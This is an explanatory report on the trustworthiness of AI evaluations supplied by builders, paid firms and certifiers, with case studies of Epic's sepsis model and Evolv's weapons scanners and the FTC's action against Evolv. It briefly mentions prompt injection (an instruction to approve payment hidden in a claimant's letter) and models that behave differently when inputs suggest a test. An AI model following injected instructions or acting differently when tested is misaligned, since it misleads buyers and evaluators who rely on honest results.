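# Why AI evaluations done by outside firms or by the model's builder are hard for business buyers to trust

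## How business buyers get evidence about an AI product

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does, how well it performs and how it fails. Companies that buy AI products rely on evaluations when deciding whether a product suits their work, but they rarely design or run the tests. The evidence usually comes from the builder (the company that developed the model or product), a firm the builder pays, a certifier, or a tester the buyer hires.

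An insurer might want to buy an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction, to handle injury claims. CLARA Analytics launched one such product in September 2026, which it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). The imaginary agent in this example reads medical records, flags claims that look fraudulent and proposes a payment.

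The insurer's purchasing manager has five pieces of evidence about the agent. The builder has supplied its own test results, in which the agent agreed with experienced adjusters on 94 percent of claims, and a favourable report that it paid a consulting firm to write. A public website ranks the language model inside the agent near the top. A certifier has confirmed that the builder manages its AI development according to a recognised standard. The insurer has also hired a small testing firm to try the agent on two hundred old claims.

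None of this evidence establishes whether the agent will handle the insurer's claims correctly. The ranking covers the language model without the software that turns it into a claims handler, and the certificate covers the builder's management. The 94 percent figure comes from claims that the builder picked. The insurer's own test is the most relevant, but it is small, and the testers could not look inside the product.

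An insurer is still responsible for the AI product it chooses. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the association of US state insurance regulators, finished a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The regulators accept that insurers will rely heavily on outside vendors, ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported, but they hold a vendor's system to the legal standards that bind the insurer. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the bulletin puts no direct requirements on vendors. Smaller insurers may lack the market power to make vendors cooperate, and the regulators have set up a task force on that problem. The law firm Kennedys lists audit rights among the contract terms insurers are to secure.

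### Words for testing and checking

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets people compare systems. People use the terms "benchmark" and "evaluation" differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls a set of tests an "evaluation". It notes that other people call a single such set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction to approve payment inside a claimant's letter.

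An audit needs requirements set in advance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as obtaining information about a product, process or organisation and judging objectively how far it meets those requirements. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that the requirements have been met. The standard adds that this statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

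Assurance is a conclusion that others can rely on, reached by someone other than the party making the claim and based on stated criteria and evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean examining both a system's results and the process behind them, throughout the system's life, with the aim of improving the system. The paper contrasts this with an audit, which mostly happens after deployment and looks for failures to comply.

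### First, second and third parties

Evaluators are also classed as first-party, second-party or third-party. A first-party evaluator is the builder itself, a second-party evaluator has a contract or a stake in the product, and a third-party evaluator has neither. People who use these labels disagree about which ones apply to the buyer and the builder's contractors.

Under the ISO/IEC standard, the second party is whoever has a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. An outside tester who works for the purchaser and under its control also counts as second-party, while a consultant the builder controls counts as first-party. AI researchers tend to classify evaluators by their contracts with the builder. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts the builder's contractors as second parties, including the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, and reserves "third party"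 for organisations that have no contract with the builder. *FLARE-AI* (2026) likewise equates second-party evaluation with contracted evaluation. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues stay closer to procurement practice, defining the second party as the other side of a contract or an auditor that side hires. Kim and colleagues require only that a third party be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

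Applied to the insurer's desk, the two main conventions give different answers for most of the pile.

| Evidence | Label under ISO/IEC | Label if contracts with the builder decide |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's own results | First-party | First-party |
| Report the builder paid for | First-party if the builder controls the work, otherwise third-party | Second-party |
| Public ranking | Third-party, if the operator is independent of the builder and not a user | Third-party, if the operator has no contract with the builder |
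| Certificate | Third-party by definition | Second-party, if the builder hired the certifier |
| Test the insurer commissioned | Second-party | Third-party |

A salesperson could truthfully call both the consulting firm's report and the certificate "third-party," even though the builder paid for both. A buyer learns more from asking who commissioned each one than from that label.

### Why buyers rely on other people's tests

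Buyers may lack the staff to test an AI product themselves. Kim and colleagues observe that many organisations that develop or deploy AI lack the capacity to design their own assurance process. Usable test data is also scarce. The insurer has plenty of old claims, but to use them it needs to know the right outcome for each, and past decisions contain mistakes. If an adjuster needs half an hour to review a file, preparing a test on a thousand claims takes 500 hours of skilled work. Some buyers build in-house testing teams, but even a well-staffed team soon finds that it cannot get some of the information it needs.

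Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, divide information about an AI product into upstream and downstream. The builder holds the upstream information, which covers training data, design methods, test protocols, records of versions and settings, error rates before release, and the safeguards around the model. Downstream information comes from the product's use and includes operating logs, complaints, incidents, and what staff do when the system proposes something odd. The organisation that deploys the product is in the position to gather this downstream information, but often nobody does.

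A thorough evaluation requires knowledge of both the model and the files it will process, and neither the builder nor the buyer has both. The builder of the claims agent knows what went into training but has never seen the insurer's files, with their faxed clinic notes and local abbreviations. The insurer knows its files but cannot tell whether the model was trained on anything like them, and it cannot inspect the model's internal workings or the logs of the builder's tests. Kalkar and colleagues find that this information gap is widest for companies that adopt AI from others. They give a public-sector example, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which impeded the audits.

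Builders' own tests have an advantage, and a buyer should not disregard them. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, says builders' internal teams have expertise and deeper access, while outsiders bring independence and a wider range of languages and professions. He regards the different kinds of evaluation as complementary.

### Two ways a report can mislead

An AI evaluation can mislead a buyer because the evaluator had a reason to be lenient or because the test does not measure what the buyer needs. Buyers tend to worry about leniency and overlook badly chosen tests, which can do as much damage.

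Specialists discuss the choice of test in terms of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real conditions. The International Network uses the example of a hiring tool to show that the right measure depends on the business. One employer may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates that the tool finds, while another may care about precision, the share of the tool's picks who are strong.

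The insurer faces the same choice. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Agent A flags 1,800 claims and catches 180 of the frauds, so its recall is 90 percent and its precision is 10 percent. Agent B flags 125 claims and catches 100 of the frauds, so its recall is 50 percent and its precision is 80 percent. An insurer with many investigators might prefer A, while one that is especially worried about accusing honest claimants would choose B. A report that gives only overall accuracy wouldn't help either insurer choose, because an agent that never flags anything is right about 9,800 claims and scores 98 percent.

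Other faults are harder to spot from a summary. A model may have trained on the test questions, which inflates its score. It may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Automatic grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. The International Network recommends that they compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample.

An evaluator can also be lenient because of a conflict of interest, a tie that gives it a reason to prefer one result, whether or not the tie changes the result. The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another party's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A consulting firm whose ownership and management are independent of the builder may still hope for next year's contract. Kalkar and colleagues see this incentive wherever builders can shop around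 for an evaluator. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, failed among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

A test can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose a university group with no tie to the builder tests the claims agent on a public collection of neatly typed motor claims and reports its overall accuracy. Nobody pressured the researchers, and every number is right, but the result is nearly useless to an insurer that handles workers' compensation from scanned medical notes. Suppose instead that the builder pays a consulting firm to run a test on a thousand closed claims, which the firm draws at random from the insurer's own files. Two adjusters decide the correct outcome of each claim before they see the agent's answer. The firm fixes its measures in advance and gives the insurer every error. The firm has a conflict of interest, but its test is good,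 and somebody else could repeat part of it to check whether any errors were left out.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical adequacy, which covers rigour and scale, from contextual validity, which is how well an evaluation fits the setting where the product is used. The university group's evaluation could be rigorous but fit that setting poorly. Credentials do not solve this problem either, because applying a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion, as Kalkar and colleagues point out.

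### Four questions about any evaluation

*Audit Cards* (2025) divides an evaluation into three stages: designing the method, running it and publishing the results. Someone with an interest in the outcome can influence any of these stages. A buyer can uncover most of that influence by asking four questions about an evaluation, whether it appears in a university paper or a vendor's brochure.

Choosing an evaluator and paying for one are separate powers. A builder that pays for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator can't reward a lenient firm with repeat business. Today, the developers of the most advanced models usually hold both powers because, as Kalkar and colleagues write, outside evaluations happen mainly when those developers agree to them or commission them. A tester hired by the buyer may also face pressure from its client, perhaps a manager who has already promised the product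 to the board.

Most outside evaluators of advanced models get only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which means that they can only send inputs and read outputs. An evaluator with this access can run two hundred old claims through the agent and find wrong payments, but can't tell whether the agent met those claims in training or which safeguards the builder switched on for the test. Limited access can lead an evaluator to miss a failure, and also to overestimate what a system can do. Smith, McKenzie and Jones, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, use the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe an evaluation confined to what the developer chooses to show.

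The buyer also has to check that the report covers the version it would buy and the use it has in mind. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, settings, data, users and purposes that the evaluator recorded, and that a new version should be reviewed again. In their example, the same model screens job applicants in one setting and drafts emails in another, and only the screening may call for independent verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators the access needed to reassess them. If the builder of the claims agent replaces the underlying language model in March, a report from January describes a version that the insurer can no longer buy.

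The last question is who controlled publication. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing and model access. Published accounts are often incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that some system cards, the documents builders issue alongside new models, mention outside evaluators without describing their methods, and some builders do not name the evaluators at all.

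A builder that controls which test results are published can mislead buyers even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the claims agent is right 90 percent of the time and the builder commissions five separate tests, each on 100 randomly chosen claims. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of about three percentage points. If the builder publishes only the best of the five, the published score will average between 93 and 94 percent. The buyer has no way to find the other four reports unless someone besides the builder is free to release them.

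## Epic's sepsis model: the builder's results and the hospital's results

For about three years, hospitals that used a sepsis alert from Epic Systems had little evidence of its accuracy beyond what Epic supplied. Epic makes electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to keep patients' charts and order drugs and tests. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive, so a warning before doctors suspected it would be valuable. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to recalculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the staff.

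Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021), Epic's internal documents and the results it had reported with researchers at some health systems gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

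Epic and researchers at the University of Michigan disagree about how much a buyer could inspect. The researchers complained that vendors kept performance documents confidential and did not put them through peer review. Epic said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the model's inputs, and that customers could find accuracy figures and training information on a company website. Both accounts can be true, because a customer could read the formula and still have no independent result to compare with Epic's. The three health systems in the training data were also anonymous, so it was hard to judge whether their patients resembled the customer's own.

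### What the accuracy figures mean

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so by Epic's figures the model would rank 76 to 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

Ward staff work with alerts, though, and to judge those they need the two measures from the fraud example. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity", which here is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags. They call precision "positive predictive value", the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Both depend on the alert threshold, whereas the AUC covers every possible threshold.

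In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Because the university's hospital was an Epic customer, the researchers had every patient's score and the record of what happened to that patient, which few outside evaluators have. The hospital had not supplied any of the model's training data. The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They used an alert threshold of 6, which the hospital was already using and which was within Epic's recommended range.

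The model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were right. The paper gives the number of hospitalisations with sepsis, with an alert and with missed sepsis, and the other numbers in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
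| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). On a ward that admits 100 such patients, it would flag about 18, of whom two would have sepsis. It would miss another four or five patients who develop sepsis. Staff would have to check roughly eight flagged patients to find one real case.

Even that overstates the benefit, since doctors had often acted already. Of the 843 patients the model flagged correctly, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged, correctly or not.

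Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. The company said their threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* describes an Epic report to one customer that supports Epic's point about false alarms. In that report, the positive predictive value was 16 percent at a threshold of 4 percent and 50 percent at a threshold of 40 percent. But raising the threshold wouldn't catch any of the 1,709 missed cases. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold can't explain the gap between the researchers' 0.63 and Epic's figure.

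### Why the results differed

One possible explanation for the gap is that the two sides counted scores from different periods of the hospital stay. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this at Michigan on 77,582 hospitalisations in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They kept the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis fixed and changed only the cut-off time. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing.

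The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. The model would then appear to have predicted what the doctor already believed. This could have happened often, because doctors' orders came before the formal criteria in 85 percent of the sepsis cases. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as possibly "cribbing doctors' suspicions". But part of the last drop occurred because records contain little information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51.

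Timing also mattered in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a study of two county emergency departments in Houston. The software raised alerts in 7,183 encounters, and 31 percent of those patients had sepsis at some point. The median warning time was zero minutes, and the positive predictive value within a six-hour window was only 7.6 percent.

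Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which show that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began. The Michigan team combined a federal surveillance definition with one that required a diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," and added that billing codes alone were imprecise.

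Changing the definition of sepsis can change the AUC considerably. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tests a later version of Epic's model against three standard definitions on the same patients and reports AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. It also cites a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range. That study was done at a different health system, so the codes may not account for all of the difference.

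The model's performance also varies between hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model at four health systems under a single definition of sepsis and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's reported range falls entirely within those limits. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients.

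Positive predictive value can fall at a new site even when the model works as well as before. Suppose a hospital matches Michigan's sensitivity of 33 percent, and the same 17 percent of patients without sepsis trigger alerts, but only 2.2 percent of its patients have sepsis. The positive predictive value drops from 12 percent to about 4 percent because there are fewer real cases to detect.

Selective reporting is the explanation with the least evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, and the averages across the tools were consistently lower than Epic's own numbers. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would differences in timing, definition and patients. Epic has chosen favourable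 examples when answering critics. It has cited a 44 percent reduction in the odds of death from sepsis, which comes from a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues that Dutta and colleagues consider highly prone to bias. But choosing examples for a press statement is very different from hiding bad test results, and these studies contain no evidence that Epic hid any.

The evidence that timing and site contributed to the gap is much stronger, because researchers varied each while keeping the model the same. Either could account for the whole gap, and nobody has published a reanalysis of Epic's original data that would show how much each contributed.

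### Payments to hospitals

Epic told reporters that it did not charge for the sepsis model. The health news outlet STAT reported in July 2021 that Epic had paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). The money came through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic started in 2017 to reward customers for switching on new features and making other upgrades.

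Epic said the programme was voluntary. To join, a hospital had to use an early-warning model for sepsis, but it could use another vendor's or build its own. Epic still awards the grants. FMOL Health, a health system in Louisiana, received $755,000 in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*. The programme's criteria range from finance to patient experience, so that sum was not a payment just for adopting one algorithm.

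These payments create a conflict of interest, because a hospital that expects a grant for switching on a sepsis model has a reason not to examine too closely whether the model works. The reports do not show that a grant changed any hospital's findings, but the payments make the number of hospitals using the model weak evidence of its quality. This matters because buyers are often reassured by a long list of other customers.

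### The rebuilt model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. These changes addressed two of the main criticisms of the original.

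Currey and Tarabichi published an early outside test of the rebuilt model in 2025. In one emergency department, it had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the original model. The four-system study by Wong and colleagues was far larger, with 227,091 encounters, and the rebuilt model beat the original at every site and on every measure. To compare hospitals, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

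| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds show why a hospital can't borrow another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This exclusion, shown in the last column, removed nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis cases, and the model could give no reliable warning for those patients.

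False alarms remain common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. But the rebuilt model keeps most of its accuracy, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, when researchers count only the scores from before doctors acted.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, before any clinician saw its scores. This avoids a weakness of the four-system study, in which live alerts could have influenced the doctors' orders that helped to define sepsis. Using the sepsis definition the hospital had trained the model on, they found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of cases, 11 percent of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was 3.4 hours.

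The figure of 0.89 somewhat overstates the model's performance. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis, although stopping at antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference. Counting every score separately, instead of once per hospital stay, also lowers the AUC. When Wong and colleagues did this at their four health systems, the rebuilt model's AUCs over the whole stay fell to between 0.72 and 0.83.

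Epic's own results for the second version agree with the outside ones. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 to Wong and colleagues, who found 0.82 to 0.92. This is good evidence that a builder's figures can be reliable when it uses a standard definition and hospitals retrain the model locally. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that step. Neither study set out to measure whether using the model reduces deaths.

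In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still using the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that when Patel and colleagues published their meta-analysis in 2026, Epic objected that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system study of the second version. The objection is correct, but the earlier studies are still relevant to hospitals using the first version.

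### What builders must disclose

Even researchers have had trouble citing Epic's results. Wong and colleagues' source for the second version's accuracy is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. Dutta and colleagues cite a document on Epic's customer website. US regulators had tried to make this kind of information easier to obtain.

Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they offer. These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performed in validation and how the maker will monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Makers also had to manage the tools' risks. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of US hospitals have certified software, according to National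 Law Review.

Such a label, often called a model card, still consists of the builder's own evidence. If one had existed in 2018, a hospital would presumably have read that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. The description of the test data might have led a careful buyer to ask the right question, which was how Epic had identified sepsis.

The model card requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC dropped only 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, rather than the 34 it had proposed, but still eliminated the model cards. When ONC proposed eliminating them, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical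 usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*.

Most changes in ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), take effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, and a few follow on January 1, 2027. After that, a hospital will depend on what the builder volunteers or must supply under their contract, unless the tool has gone through the Food and Drug Administration's separate review of medical devices. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency* notes that the agency first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that the tool came from a company other than Epic.

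## Evolv's weapons scanners: an outside test paid for by the builder

Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model had little evidence except Epic's own. Schools and stadiums that bought weapons scanners from Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, could also read a report from a university centre. Evolv paid for the test behind that report, and its executives proposed changes to the text for two months before the public saw it, but the company called the report "fully independent".

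Evolv's main product, Express, is a set of towers that visitors walk between without stopping or emptying their pockets. The towers use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of metal objects, and software flags those that look like weapons. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, said in a press release that the scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. Stadiums, museums and hospitals use them too.

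Evolv said its software held tens of thousands of weapon "signatures". In 2021 its chief executive, Peter George, said these covered "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. The company also advertised labour savings of up to 70 percent compared with metal detectors. A veterans' hospital in Buffalo has a $372,000 Evolv Express subscription, while ordinary walk-through detectors cost less than $15,000, according to Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error prone* (2025).

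Customers can adjust the scanner's sensitivity. A higher setting catches more weapons but also sets off more alarms for laptops and umbrellas, a trade-off like that of the sepsis model's alert threshold.

### The stadium test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, runs "operational exercises" in which security professionals watch a product at work and score it. It publishes the results to help venues decide what to buy. NCS4's page *Operational Exercise* describes the exercises as a service for the companies that make the products. NCS4 signs non-disclosure and service agreements with the company, sets the criteria with it and lets it review the draft.

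Much of what is known about the Evolv exercise comes from IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment. IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages of emails and drafts through a public records request. Its *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement from those documents that names Evolv as "sponsor" at a fixed price. The price does not appear, but two people familiar with the costs estimated it at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The published report did not mention Evolv's sponsorship of the exercise or the luncheons.

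Evolv drafted the scoring criteria from an NCS4 template and delivered the final version the day before the test. In August 2021 an NCS4 director wrote that the list was "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in demonstrations. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to Evolv's criteria, although the university had blacked out parts of the correspondence.

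The test took place in October 2021 at a Columbus Crew soccer match in Ohio, and it was good in some ways. The stadium's usual staff ran the scanners on a cold night, with no special briefing. The three evaluators were a retired Secret Service agent and two security representatives from live events and professional sports. Evolv says it did not choose them. The evaluators scored 41 areas from 0 (failed the requirement) to 3 (met it with nothing to improve).

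### How an average hid the knives

NCS4 released the public report in March 2022, with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. A private version, which Evolv controlled, gave separate results for each type of weapon. The public version has 25 pages and the private one has 52, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

| Item | Private report | Public report |
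|---|---|---|
| Large knives | Score of 1.3; 42% missed in 24 walkthroughs | Part of an average of 2.7 |
| Micro-compact pistols | 92% detected | Part of the same average |
| Pipes usable in bombs | Mixed results for one type | Part of the same average |

The scanner detected almost every gun but did much worse on knives, some of which it never detected. The figures from BBC News amount to 10 misses in 24 passes, a detection rate of 58 percent, though IPVM gives 53 percent. With so few passes, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 75 percent from chance alone, and a different selection of knives could move it further. Even 75 percent would be far from detecting "all the large tactical knives".

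The test also used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, IPVM reports, so a customer using a lower one should expect more misses. An evaluator commented in an early draft that Express could not detect any non-ferrous metals, such as aluminium and lead, but the comment was removed during editing.

The public average of 2.7 covered eight assessments. If knives scored 1.3, the other seven must have averaged about 2.9, so the average hid one bad score among seven very good ones. The overall score hid it even more, because every area counted equally, including whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection. If Express had scored zero on knives, its overall score would have fallen only from 2.84 to 2.81.

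Evolv's press release accurately listed the 2.7 as a "cumulative score" for test pieces, handguns, handgun parts, knives and pipe materials, and no one has shown an error in the arithmetic behind the 2.84. The evaluators were not lenient about knives, and in the private report they recommended "full transparency to potential customers". The public report misled buyers because Evolv had helped decide which features counted towards the average and which results the public could read.

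The evaluators also left out laptops, umbrellas and other large personal items, which were already known to cause false alarms, though they did test small ones. So a school could not learn from either version how often pupils' bags would set off the scanner at the setting used in the test.

### Two accounts of the editing

The report went through at least 14 drafts. When NCS4 sent the first one in December 2021, an Evolv executive, Richard Abraham, replied that the results "appear lower than expected". In January 2022 Evolv sent a list of scores it considered too low, then began marking changes in the document itself. BBC News saw a draft from January 19 in which an Evolv employee had struck out the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". In February Abraham changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar items will cause false alerts.

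NCS4 said Evolv never edited the report directly and that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback. It said it kept the master document, the evaluators approved every change to their comments, and nobody altered a rating. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, and that it wanted two versions of the report because a public list of weaknesses would give attackers "a blueprint".

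The documents support part of this defence. The knife score stayed at 1.3 in the private report, and when Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 the day before publication to delete a score of 2.3 for audible alarms, NCS4 refused. But that request contradicts Evolv's statement that it never asked for changes. NCS4 also withdrew a score of 2.0 for a sensitivity feature after Evolv called it low. The centre said the evaluators had given no feedback on the feature, but IPVM found ratings from all three of them in the original draft.

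Evolv's security argument is partly reasonable. Publishing which knife models pass undetected would help someone planning an attack, and BBC News withheld those details for that reason. A warning that the scanner had missed about four in ten large knives would have helped an attacker much less, while giving a school the information it needed.

Evolv called the results "third party validation" on the day the report came out. NCS4, however, told IPVM that its reports are observations and "not research output or a validation of capabilities".

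### What the buyers received

Evolv offered the private report to customers and prospective customers who asked for it and signed a non-disclosure agreement. This helped only buyers who knew a fuller version existed. The television station WCNC Charlotte reported that Columbus City Schools, in the city where the test took place, did not receive a copy before buying scanners. The school district in Charlotte, North Carolina, had spent about $16.5 million with Evolv by 2023. The district praised the company's openness but could not say when it had learned of the results.

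Schools in Charlotte found 31 guns on campus in 2021–22. After the district replaced random searches with scanners, they found only three in the part of the following school year that the station covered. The drop could mean that pupils had stopped bringing guns, but the count leaves out any guns that went undetected.

In October 2022, a scanner in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Staff then raised the scanners' sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50 percent, according to the FTC. The district removed the scanners, and its superintendent said they suited arenas and stadiums rather than schools.

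The public learned of the private results only because the university mistakenly released the report to IPVM. When NBC Chicago later asked for a copy, the university refused.

### The FTC's complaint and order

On November 26, 2024, the FTC sued Evolv and announced a settlement. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint's two counts. In the first, the FTC alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that higher settings produced so many false alarms that Express lost much of its promised advantage over metal detectors.

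The second count concerned only the NCS4 report. The FTC alleged that Evolv had promoted the test as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored the centre's luncheons. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told NBC Chicago that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, only its past marketing. That is hard to reconcile with the first count, although the order left Evolv free to keep selling the scanner.

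A federal court approved the order on December 5. Its terms, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bar Evolv from making misleading or unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labour costs, its use of AI, or "testing, or the results of any testing". Its evidence for such claims must be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so a favourable average would not be enough if other results contradicted it. The order doesn't require Evolv to give buyers its test reports.

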